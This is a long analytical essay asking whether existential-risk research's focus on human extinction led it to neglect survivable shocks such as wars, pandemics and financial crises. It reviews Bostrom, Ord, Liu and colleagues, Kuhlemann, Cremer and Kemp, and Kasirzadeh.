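# Did a Focus on Human Extinction Blind Existential-Risk Research to Smaller Shocks?

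## What existential-risk research studies and what it is accused of missing

Existential-risk research is a small academic field that studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its researchers work on dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Critics, several of them inside the field, say this focus on the worst case left researchers badly placed to notice or weigh smaller shocks, such as wars, pandemics and financial crises that humanity survives but that can leave the world more dangerous. The complaint is hard to assess because it mixes a judgement about priorities with claims about forecasting, probability and cause.

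### From a thought experiment to a field

The idea that extinction is uniquely bad owes much to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, though he supposed most people would think the opposite. At today's population of about 8 billion, killing the last 1% would add some 80 million deaths to a toll already close to 8 billion. Parfit thought this was so much worse because it would also prevent everything that later generations would have done and been. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that some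 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years.

Parfit's comparison depends on giving weight to people who may never exist, which many philosophers refuse to do. Jan Narveson held that utilitarians favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The comparison also depends on the surviving 1% managing to rebuild. If the war leaves them so weak that the next famine or epidemic kills them all, it has still led to extinction, and most of the difference Parfit saw between that war and one that kills everyone disappears. Much of the later argument about smaller shocks concerns this kind of recovery after lower death tolls.

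Scientists worried about human extinction well before Parfit wrote. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and its Doomsday Clock followed two years later, as Beard and Bronson (2023) recount in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*. But Beard and Torres date the start of the unified field to *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier authors had mostly studied one threat at a time. Bostrom grouped these threats into a single class, argued that it needed its own methods, and complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risk.

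Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (the university closed it in 2024). Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, list the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014), with smaller groups in Kyoto and Freiburg. Much of the growth came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Beard and Torres think that effective altruists may be a significant majority of the field's scholars. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's assumptions, says philanthropists have given the field's institutions hundreds of millions of dollars.

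### What the terms cover

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later defined it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Ord's definition.

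Both definitions cover more than extinction. A permanent world dictatorship would qualify even if every human survived. Bostrom sorted the outcomes into four groups. In "bangs", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In "crunches", people survive but never reach a more advanced stage, for example because civilisation collapses and the easily extracted coal and oil are gone. In "shrieks", an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a tiny part of what was possible. In "whimpers", it arises but slowly loses whatever made it valuable. It is therefore slightly unfair to say that the field defined its subject as extinction, but fairer to say that it emphasised extinction. Bostrom judged crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them play "a dominant role in our thinking at this point".

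Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe it as covering risks of serious harm on a planetary scale, of which existential risks are the most severe. A catastrophe is existential if humanity cannot recover from it. There is less agreement on how severe an event must be to qualify as a global catastrophe. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), would count an event with 10 million deaths. Later work often sets the threshold at the death of about 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people today. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving avoids both terms in an essay because people use them in different ways. It instead distinguishes "Level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions, from "Level 2" events, which kill everyone.

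### Bostrom's grid and the maxipok rule

The 2002 paper also has a place for shocks that fall short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom classified risks by scope, meaning how many people a risk threatens, and by intensity, meaning how badly it affects each of them. An endurable harm is one that its victims can recover from or learn to live with. A terminal harm kills them or cripples their lives beyond repair. Bostrom's own examples fill the boxes:

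| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The present dispute concerns the global endurable category. Besides damage to the ozone layer, Bostrom put into it threats to biodiversity, moderate global warming, global recessions ("even major ones") and, possibly, a temporary worldwide dark age. He also included a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade. He called such events "extremely horrible" and warned against reading "endurable" as "acceptable", though in the same paper he called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples" from the standpoint of the species.

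Governments have begun to make the same distinction. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the minister Andrew Leigh separated recessions, financial crises, floods, fires and wars, after which "recovery is possible", from risks that could permanently end humanity.

An event's place in the grid depends on what happens after it. A conventional world war is endurable if it stays conventional and the survivors rebuild. Anyone who classifies it as "endurable" has therefore already made a forecast about its aftermath, so the classification is not evidence that the aftermath will be safe.

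Bostrom ended the paper with a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, for people who act out of concern for humankind as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He acknowledged that there are other moral aims besides preventing terminal global disaster.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against maxipok, gives a formula that separates what the rule counts from what it leaves out. Let *P* be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if it does. The subscript *b* marks a baseline in which one wastes the money or time at hand, and *x* marks some action. The value that the action adds is

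$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

The left-hand term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Under maxipok, only the left-hand term counts. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. If *K* is 1 in the baseline, the left-hand term is +0.01 and the right-hand term is −0.05. The world government would make things worse on balance, but someone following maxipok would still choose it.

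A survivable shock could enter the same formula through *P* or *K*. Preventing a large conventional war might raise *P*, if such wars make existential catastrophe more likely. It might raise *K*, if the war would otherwise leave worse institutions that never improve. The war's deaths also belong in *K*, but they are very few compared with a future of trillions of lives. Someone who follows maxipok therefore has only one reason to work on survivable shocks, their effect on *P*.

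That can still be a strong reason. Bostrom noted that measures to contain limited epidemics would also reduce the existential risk from pandemics, and thought that more spending on them would probably be worthwhile even apart from existential risk. He also said the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that they do.

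### How large a mid-severity shock is

A mid-severity disruption is a shock that does great harm across countries but that humanity survives and can recover from. Three examples from the past 110 years show the scale. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, just under 3% of the world's population, though estimates vary widely. The Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million, or 3% to 4%. COVID-19 killed more than 25 million, or about 0.3%, according to *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's talk on how the risks have changed since his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

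All three pass Bostrom and Ćirković's 10-million threshold, but they fall far short of 10% of humanity and don't reach the "hundreds of millions" of Coefficient Giving's Level 1. A researcher who adopts either of the higher thresholds therefore excludes the worst events in living memory.

Deaths are also a poor measure of some of these shocks. *What could go wrong?*, a post about a catalogue of possible societal crises, lists 23 kinds of economic crisis, including systemic banking crises, hyperinflation and mass unemployment, and 15 kinds of conflict between states. A banking crisis may kill few people directly. If it matters to humanity's survival, it does so by affecting governments, trade and trust between countries, and there is no simple unit for measuring those effects.

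### Four claims inside the charge

Critics usually list the 2008 financial crisis, the rise of populist politics, the spread of social media and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They draw several conclusions from such lists, and a person could accept any one of these conclusions while rejecting the others.

The mildest accusation is about priority, that the field gave survivable shocks too little of its attention and money. Publication and grant records can show how much it gave, but judging whether a share of 5% or 20% is too little requires a standard. Central banks, health ministries and armies already spend heavily on recessions, influenza and war, so a small field could sensibly have chosen problems that fewer people were working on. Effective altruists make this argument explicitly when they rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. A critic therefore has to show that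 more work on survivable shocks would have done more good than the work it displaced, and has to say what counts as good. If the goal is to reduce existential risk, the critic needs evidence about *P*. A critic who wants to prevent suffering now is making a different but legitimate argument, which is a disagreement with the field's values.

A stronger claim is that the field failed to foresee these shocks. Testing it requires dated statements from before each event, preferably with probabilities, and a comparison with what other informed people expected at the time, because hindsight can make the field's foresight look better or worse than it was. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that modern travel, food trade and city life may have made a global pandemic "more likely than ever before", which shows some foresight but gives no date or number to check. Ord acknowledges that the nuclear situation after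 the invasion of Ukraine was markedly worse than anyone anticipated while he was writing *The Precipice*, but "anyone" includes diplomats and generals as well as philosophers. If every profession missed the same event, that is little evidence of a failing particular to existential-risk research.

Some critics say that researchers misjudged the risk of extinction itself by leaving out ways that survivable shocks could lead to it. This is the most serious criticism for the field because it applies even if one accepts the field's own goal. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk to effective altruists, argues that researchers study hazards one by one, as if they were nearly independent, and neglect the vulnerabilities and exposures that determine how much damage a hazard does. One way to estimate total risk, which Bostrom called the direct way, is to list the specific ways to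 fail, assign each a probability and add them up, so the total will be too low if the list leaves one out.

This would be a real error only if the missing routes are probable enough to matter and the existing estimates do not already include them. The second condition is less obvious than critics sometimes assume. Each of Bostrom's four lists has an entry for "something unforeseen", and the paper's overall figure, a probability of existential disaster of at least 25%, was a subjective judgement on the evidence as a whole. We cannot tell from the number alone whether that judgement allowed for indirect routes. We also cannot check it against a track record. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that extinction would require events that are either historically very improbable or unprecedented. The evidence therefore has to come from the intermediate steps: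 whether moderate shocks spread from one system to another, how often they stop, and whether they leave societies more exposed to the next shock or better prepared for it.

The last claim, which makes the charge a serious one, is that the focus on extinction itself caused the neglect. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the Cambridge centre, come close to this claim when they warn that too strong a focus on certain kinds of risk "potentially blinds us to others". But they say "potentially", and they add that attention to different risks need not be a zero-sum game.

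The field's history offers several rival explanations. Beard and Torres trace the early interest in a few exotic technologies to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits. They say the habit of following a single chain from trigger to catastrophe came from scientists who had studied nuclear war and pollution decades earlier. They also suggest that scholars may have kept quiet about the field's weaknesses for fear of losing funding. Any of these could have narrowed the field's view whether or not its members cared mainly about extinction. Comparing researchers who have similar training and funding but differ in how much they focus on extinction would help separate the explanations. An experiment could test the psychological explanation more directly by asking some people to think about extinction and others not to, then measuring how much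 each group worries about smaller disasters.

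## The argument that indirect and slow routes to catastrophe were left out

Three law and policy scholars, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), made an early and detailed case that existential-risk researchers had studied too few of the ways humanity could end. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, they accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid. Most researchers had looked for a single event, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, that could kill everyone within a fairly short time. But humanity could end without such an event, because several lesser shocks could weaken a society until one more brings it down. None of those shocks would qualify as an existential risk by itself.

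Liu and colleagues call these slower, more tangled declines "boring apocalypses" because, in their reading of history, civilisations mostly fell through long and complicated processes. The historians they cite don't all describe slow decline. Jared Diamond described protracted collapses, but Niall Ferguson compared civilisations to a sandcastle that stands until one more grain makes it cave in. The two accounts are compatible if weakness builds up slowly and failure then comes fast, which is roughly how Liu and colleagues use them.

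Their practical worry is that if governments prevented pandemics and nuclear war, people might think the danger had passed, even though social strife or ecosystem collapse could still destroy them decades later. A simple technical fix could also give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms. The paper goes too far in suggesting that blocking one path might have "no effect" on whether catastrophe happens. If nuclear war accounts for 1 percentage point of an 11% risk, preventing it would leave most of the risk in place but still lower the total to about 10%, unless the preventive measures created some new danger.

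### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study earthquakes and floods have long divided risk into parts, and Liu and colleagues borrow their formula:

$$\text{Existential risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

The hazard is the outside event that starts the harm. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes the harm worse, and exposure is the contact between the two. In their example, an earthquake endangers people only if the buildings and institutions around them cannot withstand it (vulnerability) and are in an earthquake zone (exposure). *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* uses a more everyday example, in which a peanut is the hazard, an allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure.

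Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to disaster research for effective altruists, adds two more parts that disaster researchers often include: people's capacity to prepare and cope, and their response. A response can do harm as well as good, as when someone giving first aid to a gunshot victim tries to cut out the bullet and makes the wound worse. Cooke also describes how harm spreads. An earthquake that destroys a village's only granary may cause famine, and then fighting, among people the shaking didn't hurt.

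The formula is unsuitable for calculation. Liu and colleagues say in a note that it is not a mathematically valid equation, and Cooke gives a similar warning. A society's vulnerability, for example, has no unit of measurement. The multiplication signs mean that reducing any one of the three factors reduces the risk. An asteroid that would darken the sky becomes less dangerous if engineers can deflect it or if people can produce food without sunlight.

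Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so large that a society's robustness would hardly matter. Their examples include a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes our part of space uninhabitable, and the shutdown of the computer simulation in which, on one philosophical hypothesis, we live. The only useful measure against such hazards is to prevent them. Cooke thinks exposure is worth studying even when a hazard would reach everyone, because one can still ask how everyone came to be exposed. Somebody has to decide to run the experiment or build the machine, and they could usually stop at several points.

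They also deny that the field is looking "in the wrong places", since the hazards it has identified could end humanity by themselves. Their criticism is that the field's list of hazards is incomplete, which is a much milder charge than blindness.

### Why a survivable shock can be the likelier killer

An invented example shows how much an incomplete list could matter. It uses ordinary probabilities instead of the formula's three terms. Suppose that one rare hazard has a 0.0001 chance of occurring in any year, or once in 10,000 years on average, and is nearly certain to destroy civilisation. Suppose also that a much more common shock has a 0.05 chance of occurring each year, or once in 20 years. When it occurs, it has a 0.1 chance of spreading through the food, energy and financial systems on which most people depend. If it does spread, there is a 0.05 chance that societies fail and never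 recover. The yearly probability that the common shock ends in permanent collapse is

$$0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00025$$

Over a century, the common shock has about a 2.5% chance of destroying civilisation and the rare hazard about a 1% chance. Yet a researcher who lists only hazards that kill directly would include the rare hazard and omit the common shock, because 199 out of 200 such shocks end without a collapse.

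The conclusion depends heavily on the last number, the chance of permanent failure, which we know least about. If it is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the two dangers are equal. If it is 0.005, the common shock is only a quarter as dangerous as the rare hazard. The absence of past collapses would not help much in choosing between these values, because even with the original numbers there is a 95% chance of getting through two centuries without a collapse.

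If the common shock destroys civilisation by starting a nuclear war, a careful estimate of the total risk from nuclear war already includes that risk, so adding it again would count the same catastrophe twice.

### Four kinds of weakness

Most of *Governing Boring Apocalypses* is a classification of vulnerabilities and exposures, which the authors hope will direct researchers to things they have missed. They sort both by how people come to have them. The examples in this table are theirs:

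| Kind | How it arises | A vulnerability | An exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Simply from existing as humans on Earth | Our bodies need a steady supply of food, water, air and light | Asteroids can hit the planet we live on |
| Passive | From failing to act or, for exposure, as an indirect result of pursuing other aims | We have no working asteroid defence | Overfishing wears down a natural system we rely on |
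| Active | From careless action or, for exposure, as a direct result of pursuing other aims | Farmers everywhere grow the same few staple crops | Enthusiasts send radio messages that hostile aliens might receive |
| Intentional | From a deliberate choice | Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning | States keep nuclear weapons to deter their enemies |

The passive, active and intentional vulnerabilities correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, which helps lawyers because it suggests who could act differently. No law can remove our need for oxygen, but a government can fund an asteroid defence or encourage farmers to grow more varied crops, so that one engineered plant disease could not destroy most of the harvest.

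Liu and colleagues divide both passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. A flaw in a computer chip used worldwide is a built vulnerability. Incentives that stop agencies from cooperating on a known danger are institutional. Deep distrust of the authorities is cultural, and it can cause people to ignore instructions during a disaster.

Intentional vulnerability is the least obvious kind, because it seems odd that anyone would choose it. The United States lets central commanders launch nuclear missiles as soon as they receive a warning of attack. Warnings can be false, so this raises the chance of an accidental war, but it is also meant to deter an attack. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued that deterrence requires some chance of the weapons going off, because weapons that would certainly never be used would deter nobody. On a smaller scale, the US government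 spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. People cared about safety, but they also had reasons of history and identity to go back.

The classification is rather untidy. Misaligned AI is listed among the intentional vulnerabilities, and AI in general among the indirect exposures. Supervolcanoes are listed as an exposure, though an eruption is plainly a hazard. The authors admit that the line between active and passive is thin, and that many of their examples already feature prominently in the field's literature. The tables contain no probabilities, so readers can't tell from them whether a chip flaw or the end of the universe's present physical laws deserves more work.

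The classification's main practical use is to give researchers a reason to take adaptation seriously, which they lack if they think only about events that kill everyone. If collapse can follow from a survivable event, then stored food, sturdier electricity grids and governments that people trust all reduce existential risk. These measures would also help in ordinary disasters. Liu and colleagues add that reforms can create new weaknesses, just as medical treatment sometimes causes harm.

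### How a local failure becomes a global one

A theory of indirect routes has to explain what else must happen for a smaller shock, such as a failed harvest in one region, to lead to a global catastrophe. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into three components: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and people's failure to prevent or limit the damage. In its main example, a large asteroid hits the Earth because nobody has the technology to deflect it. Winds carry dust from the impact around the planet, and the dust blocks sunlight for so long that food production fails and people cannot make up the shortage.

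A critical system, in their definition, is any system whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Some are physical or biological, such as the climate and the cells of the body. Others are social and technical, such as health care, electricity and the food supply, which keep the population at its present size and help people recover from shocks.

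Failures can spread in several ways. Wind and ocean currents carry dust and toxins. Viruses copy themselves and travel through airports, and computer worms do the same through digital networks. Ideas can spread too, including instructions that help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan as an example of people failing to prevent a disaster. The authorities who supervised the nuclear industry there were also supposed to promote it.

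They then map eight scenarios onto the systems and spread mechanisms. This shows that an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all cause mass starvation by reducing sunlight. Specialists who study these hazards separately may see deflecting asteroids, monitoring volcanoes and reducing nuclear arsenals as the obvious responses. A researcher who studies them together will notice that ways of producing food without sunlight could save people in all three cases, and would therefore value alternative foods more than specialists who each count only the benefit for their own hazard. Avin and colleagues do not conclude that such measures should come first, since that also depends on their cost, how well they work and how likely each hazard is.

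This is good evidence that studying hazards one at a time can hide useful options, but weaker evidence about survivable shocks. The eight scenarios are the three above plus a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI and the sudden end of a geoengineering project. The researchers picked familiar scenarios that people already considered plausible. One could put a banking crisis or a conventional war through the same three steps, but the researchers didn't do so, and it is unclear where either would end.

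*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* also complicates the claim that the field left indirect routes out. Its authors worked at the Cambridge centre and, according to the centre's page on the paper, presented it at a conference there in 2016. Liu and colleagues presented their paper at the same event. Some years later, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, returned to the subject, and nine of its twelve authors belonged to the centre. Part of the field has therefore worked on indirect routes for a decade, though this does not show how much that work influenced everyone else.

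### "Sexy" and "unsexy" risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who was then a doctoral student at University College London, attributed the neglect partly to psychology. *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann 2018) divided global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. By Cooke's summary, a sexy risk fits neatly into an academic discipline, as asteroids fit into astronomy. It arrives suddenly, within hours or at most a few years, and advanced technology is its cause, its cure or both. Hostile AI and asteroid strikes are typical examples. An unsexy risk, such as climate change, crosses disciplines and builds up so gradually that people's idea of what is normal changes with it. It comes mainly from everyday behaviour, and reducing it may require large social changes.

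In a talk that the Cambridge centre published as *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann said the sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people play down the unsexy ones or treat them as some other kind of problem. She thought the unsexy risks might be far more urgent.

Kuhlemann's distinction depends on how quickly a risk arrives and how neatly it fits a field of study, and has little to do with how many people die. A pandemic counts as "sexy" because it comes quickly and epidemiologists know how to study it, even if nearly everyone survives. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was sudden as well. Kuhlemann may have explained why researchers pay too little attention to slow damage, but her typology doesn't explain why they would overlook COVID-19 or a war. Her explanation also doesn't require a preoccupation with extinction, since a newspaper editor who has never heard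 of existential risk might also prefer asteroids to soil erosion.

Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, which she calls the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk. Cooke says the vast majority of scholars in the field do not take it seriously. In HuffPost UK's *We Can't Tackle Overpopulation When The Time Comes*, Kuhlemann compares human population growth to that of a mammal species without predators, but admits that nobody can draw a precise line between a sustainable population and an unsustainable one. But unlike such a species, people in most countries are choosing to have fewer children. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then fall. Kuhlemann could answer that even 8 billion is too many, but that is hard to test without such a line.

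She could also say that her theory predicts her colleagues' indifference. That reply is weak, because scholars would be just as indifferent if the risk were small. To show bias, we need a danger whose size we can establish independently, and evidence that researchers gave it less attention than they gave to more exciting dangers of similar size.

### Categories and methods

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at the Oxford and Cambridge centres, argued that nobody understands human society and the Earth system well enough to separate the catastrophes that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects from those that could not. Economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead, and Cremer and Kemp thought it unlikely that anyone could say which disasters would make no difference centuries later. They therefore called the boundary between existential and other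 global catastrophes arbitrary. They objected for similar reasons to Ord's division between direct risks and risk factors.

This seems partly right. Some cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred, and a 10-kilometre asteroid is plainly more likely to end humanity than a mild recession. The argument from ignorance also applies to both sides. If we cannot predict the long-run effects of catastrophes, we can neither dismiss the survivable ones nor assume that they matter much.

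Cremer and Kemp more usefully suggest asking how much an event would raise the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world when it happens, rather than whether it is an existential risk. For example, stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere, does not appear to threaten humanity directly. But a nuclear war or a solar flare could stop the spraying for a long time, and the warming it had been holding back would then arrive quickly, while people were already dealing with the first disaster. Someone who assesses each hazard separately could judge both the spraying and the solar flare to be survivable without considering their combined effect. Cremer and Kemp also suggest that even smaller volcanic eruptions could do catastrophic harm by setting off failures elsewhere.

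Cremer and Kemp trace some of the focus on hazards to technological determinism, the belief that people will inevitably develop any powerful technology. Anyone who believes this has little reason to ask how humanity came to be exposed to a technology, or whether it could avoid the exposure. Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. This case shows that restraint is sometimes possible, but not that governments could hold back a technology with far greater military or commercial value. If Cremer and Kemp are right about determinism, it is a separate cause of neglect from the focus on extinction, because a researcher who cared only about preventing extinction but thought governments could control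 technology would still have good reason to study exposure.

Cremer and Kemp also thought the search for direct killers rewarded speculation, because it favoured dangers for which someone could imagine a complete story ending in extinction. Their example was that the field prioritised AI over climate change, for which there was much more data. In 2021 they described the story about extinction from AI as "far from complete" and said it relied on assumptions about systems that nobody had built. Ord had himself called it the most speculative case for a major risk in *The Precipice*. AI has become far more capable since then, so these remarks are a poor guide to the evidence now. Cremer and Kemp did not want researchers to stop studying hazards, and they accepted that work on unseen risks would always involve some speculation.

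### Indirect routes from AI

The argument about indirect routes also applies to AI. Liu and colleagues observed that work on AI risk concentrated on a superintelligence with goals that conflict with ours, and they described some less direct dangers. AI surveillance could help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or make deterrence less stable by allowing one nuclear power to locate another's hidden weapons. Unemployment and computer-generated propaganda might damage the cooperation that countries need against every other global danger, even if they killed nobody. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, developed this contrast into two hypotheses. The "decisive" hypothesis is that a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions from many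 AI systems gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation, mass surveillance and job losses have already destroyed much of people's trust in institutions and each other. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, suspicion hampers relief efforts and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without taking humanity with them. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach every country, but the dispute is over whether such a shock could prevent recovery, which the pandemic did not do. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the accumulative model still needs validation, and proposes to test it with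 simulations and historical data.

### Judging how likely the indirect routes are

Cooke imagines another catastrophe, in which climate change, inequality and AI-made misinformation drive a group of eco-terrorists to steal the technology for making several deadly pathogens, which they release at airports around the world. Humanity dies out, in large part because dysfunctional governments respond too late. Cooke asks whether we should call this extinction from synthetic biology. The label would be accurate, but it would obscure several chances to prevent the disaster, such as better laboratory security or a more competent public health service.

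Every condition added to a story like this makes it less probable, even though the story is persuasive because each step seems to lead naturally to the next. If it has five steps and each has a 20% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about 1 in 3,000. But there may be thousands of such stories, and their combined probability could be large even if each is tiny. Describing more of them cannot settle whether it is large, and none of the critics discussed here estimates the total.

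The people they criticise have not ignored the problem entirely. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* acknowledges that Bostrom and Ord both allowed for surprises, and that Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30. But such an allowance is no substitute for studying how shocks spread. The talk also mentions a conversation with John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change and existential risk. He apparently said that he did not think cascading risks were worth investigating, though this is one person's account of a private exchange. If it is accurate, Halstead might be right that the risk is small, but confirming that would take at least a brief investigation.

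The speaker acknowledges that the claim that the world is too complex for simple causal stories is partly a way of seeing things, which the speaker does not expect to be able to prove, and that it makes setting priorities hard. The speaker studies solar geoengineering, which includes aerosol spraying and could reduce the dangers of warming while creating dangers of its own. The usual advice for a complex system is to stay within conditions we know to be safe, but this does not help when both using the technology and refusing it might end badly. Whoever has to decide still needs a rough idea of which chain of events is more likely.

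## The reply that survivable shocks lie outside the field's purpose

Many defenders of existential-risk research would grant that it paid little attention to recessions, conventional wars and pandemics on the scale of COVID-19. They argue that this was not an error, because the field exists to prevent the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects and survivable shocks fall outside that purpose. The strength of this reply depends on how good the reasons are for keeping the field so narrow, and on whether survivable shocks really lie outside it.

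### The value of a tiny cut in risk

The best-known reason is a piece of arithmetic. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at any one time. If a life lasts a century, that makes room for

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{100 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16} \text{ lives}$$

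Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation, more than the Second World War killed. Bostrom considered the estimate conservative because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. A donor who accepts it, and could either prevent another war of that size or fund this cut in risk, should fund the cut, as long as the war would not itself affect humanity's long-term survival.

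Bostrom openly stated his moral assumptions that the value of lives can be added up and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they exist yet. He also admitted in a note that philosophers have not settled how to treat extremely small chances of enormous gains.

The arithmetic also assumes that humanity, once past the present danger, would last the full billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like this one are inflated, and this assumption is one possible reason. If every century instead carried a one-in-six risk of extinction, which is Ord's figure for existential catastrophe in this century, humanity would last an average of only five more centuries after surviving this one. With 8 billion people alive at a time, those five centuries would contain about 40 billion lives, and the same cut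 in this century's risk would save about 400 of them instead of 100 million.

Bostrom gave reasons to expect the risk to fall. Once people live in self-supporting colonies in space, no disaster on one planet could kill everyone, and a very advanced civilisation would have few dangerous technologies left to discover. These are reasonable guesses, but the argument depends heavily on them.

The case for putting extinction first can hold even if humanity's future is much shorter. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres: The Case Against Longtermism* (2021) points out that trillions of people could still live if humanity lasted only as long as an average mammal species. Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre, thinks good policies might cut existential risk by 1% to 10%. If a trillion people are still to come and the risk is one in six, a relative cut of 1% would save about 1.7 billion lives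 in expectation, and this estimate doesn't depend on minuscule probabilities.

### Who already deals with ordinary disasters

Reducing existential risk, however valuable, wouldn't justify a separate field if other people were already working on it. Defenders say that hardly anyone was, whereas ordinary disasters already had well-funded institutions. In a note to the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that a million dollars could transform research on existential risk, but the same money spent on world peace would be "like a drop in the ocean".

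Bostrom also explained the neglect in economic terms. Preventing extinction is a public good, because nobody can be excluded from the benefit, so markets supply too little of it. Governments also supply too little, since most of the beneficiaries have not been born and even a world state would capture only a small part of the gain. Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021) makes the same case using effective altruism's usual tests for ranking problems. Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, says that people worried about the far future spend less on climate change than on engineered pathogens or AI partly because so many others already work on climate change.

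The methods also differ. People learned to handle floods, fires and influenza by trial and error through repeated disasters. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so researchers have to use theory to reason about events that have never happened. Specialists in that kind of reasoning may have little to offer a central bank preparing for a financial crisis.

This argument is convincing about the management of ordinary disasters, but less convincing about their side effects. A finance ministry that expects a recession will forecast output and unemployment, but it is unlikely to ask whether the recession will make two nuclear powers less willing to negotiate ten years later. If existential-risk researchers leave recessions to the finance ministry, no one will study that question. Since these researchers favor neglected problems, they should find it more attractive for that reason.

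### Kent's case for studying the extremes

The physicist Adrian Kent found a good example of experts giving too little weight to extinction in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called that safe.

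Kent multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not justify this one. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent said that a bound is not an estimate. The true risk might well be zero, and the physicists also had theoretical arguments, which he did not dispute.

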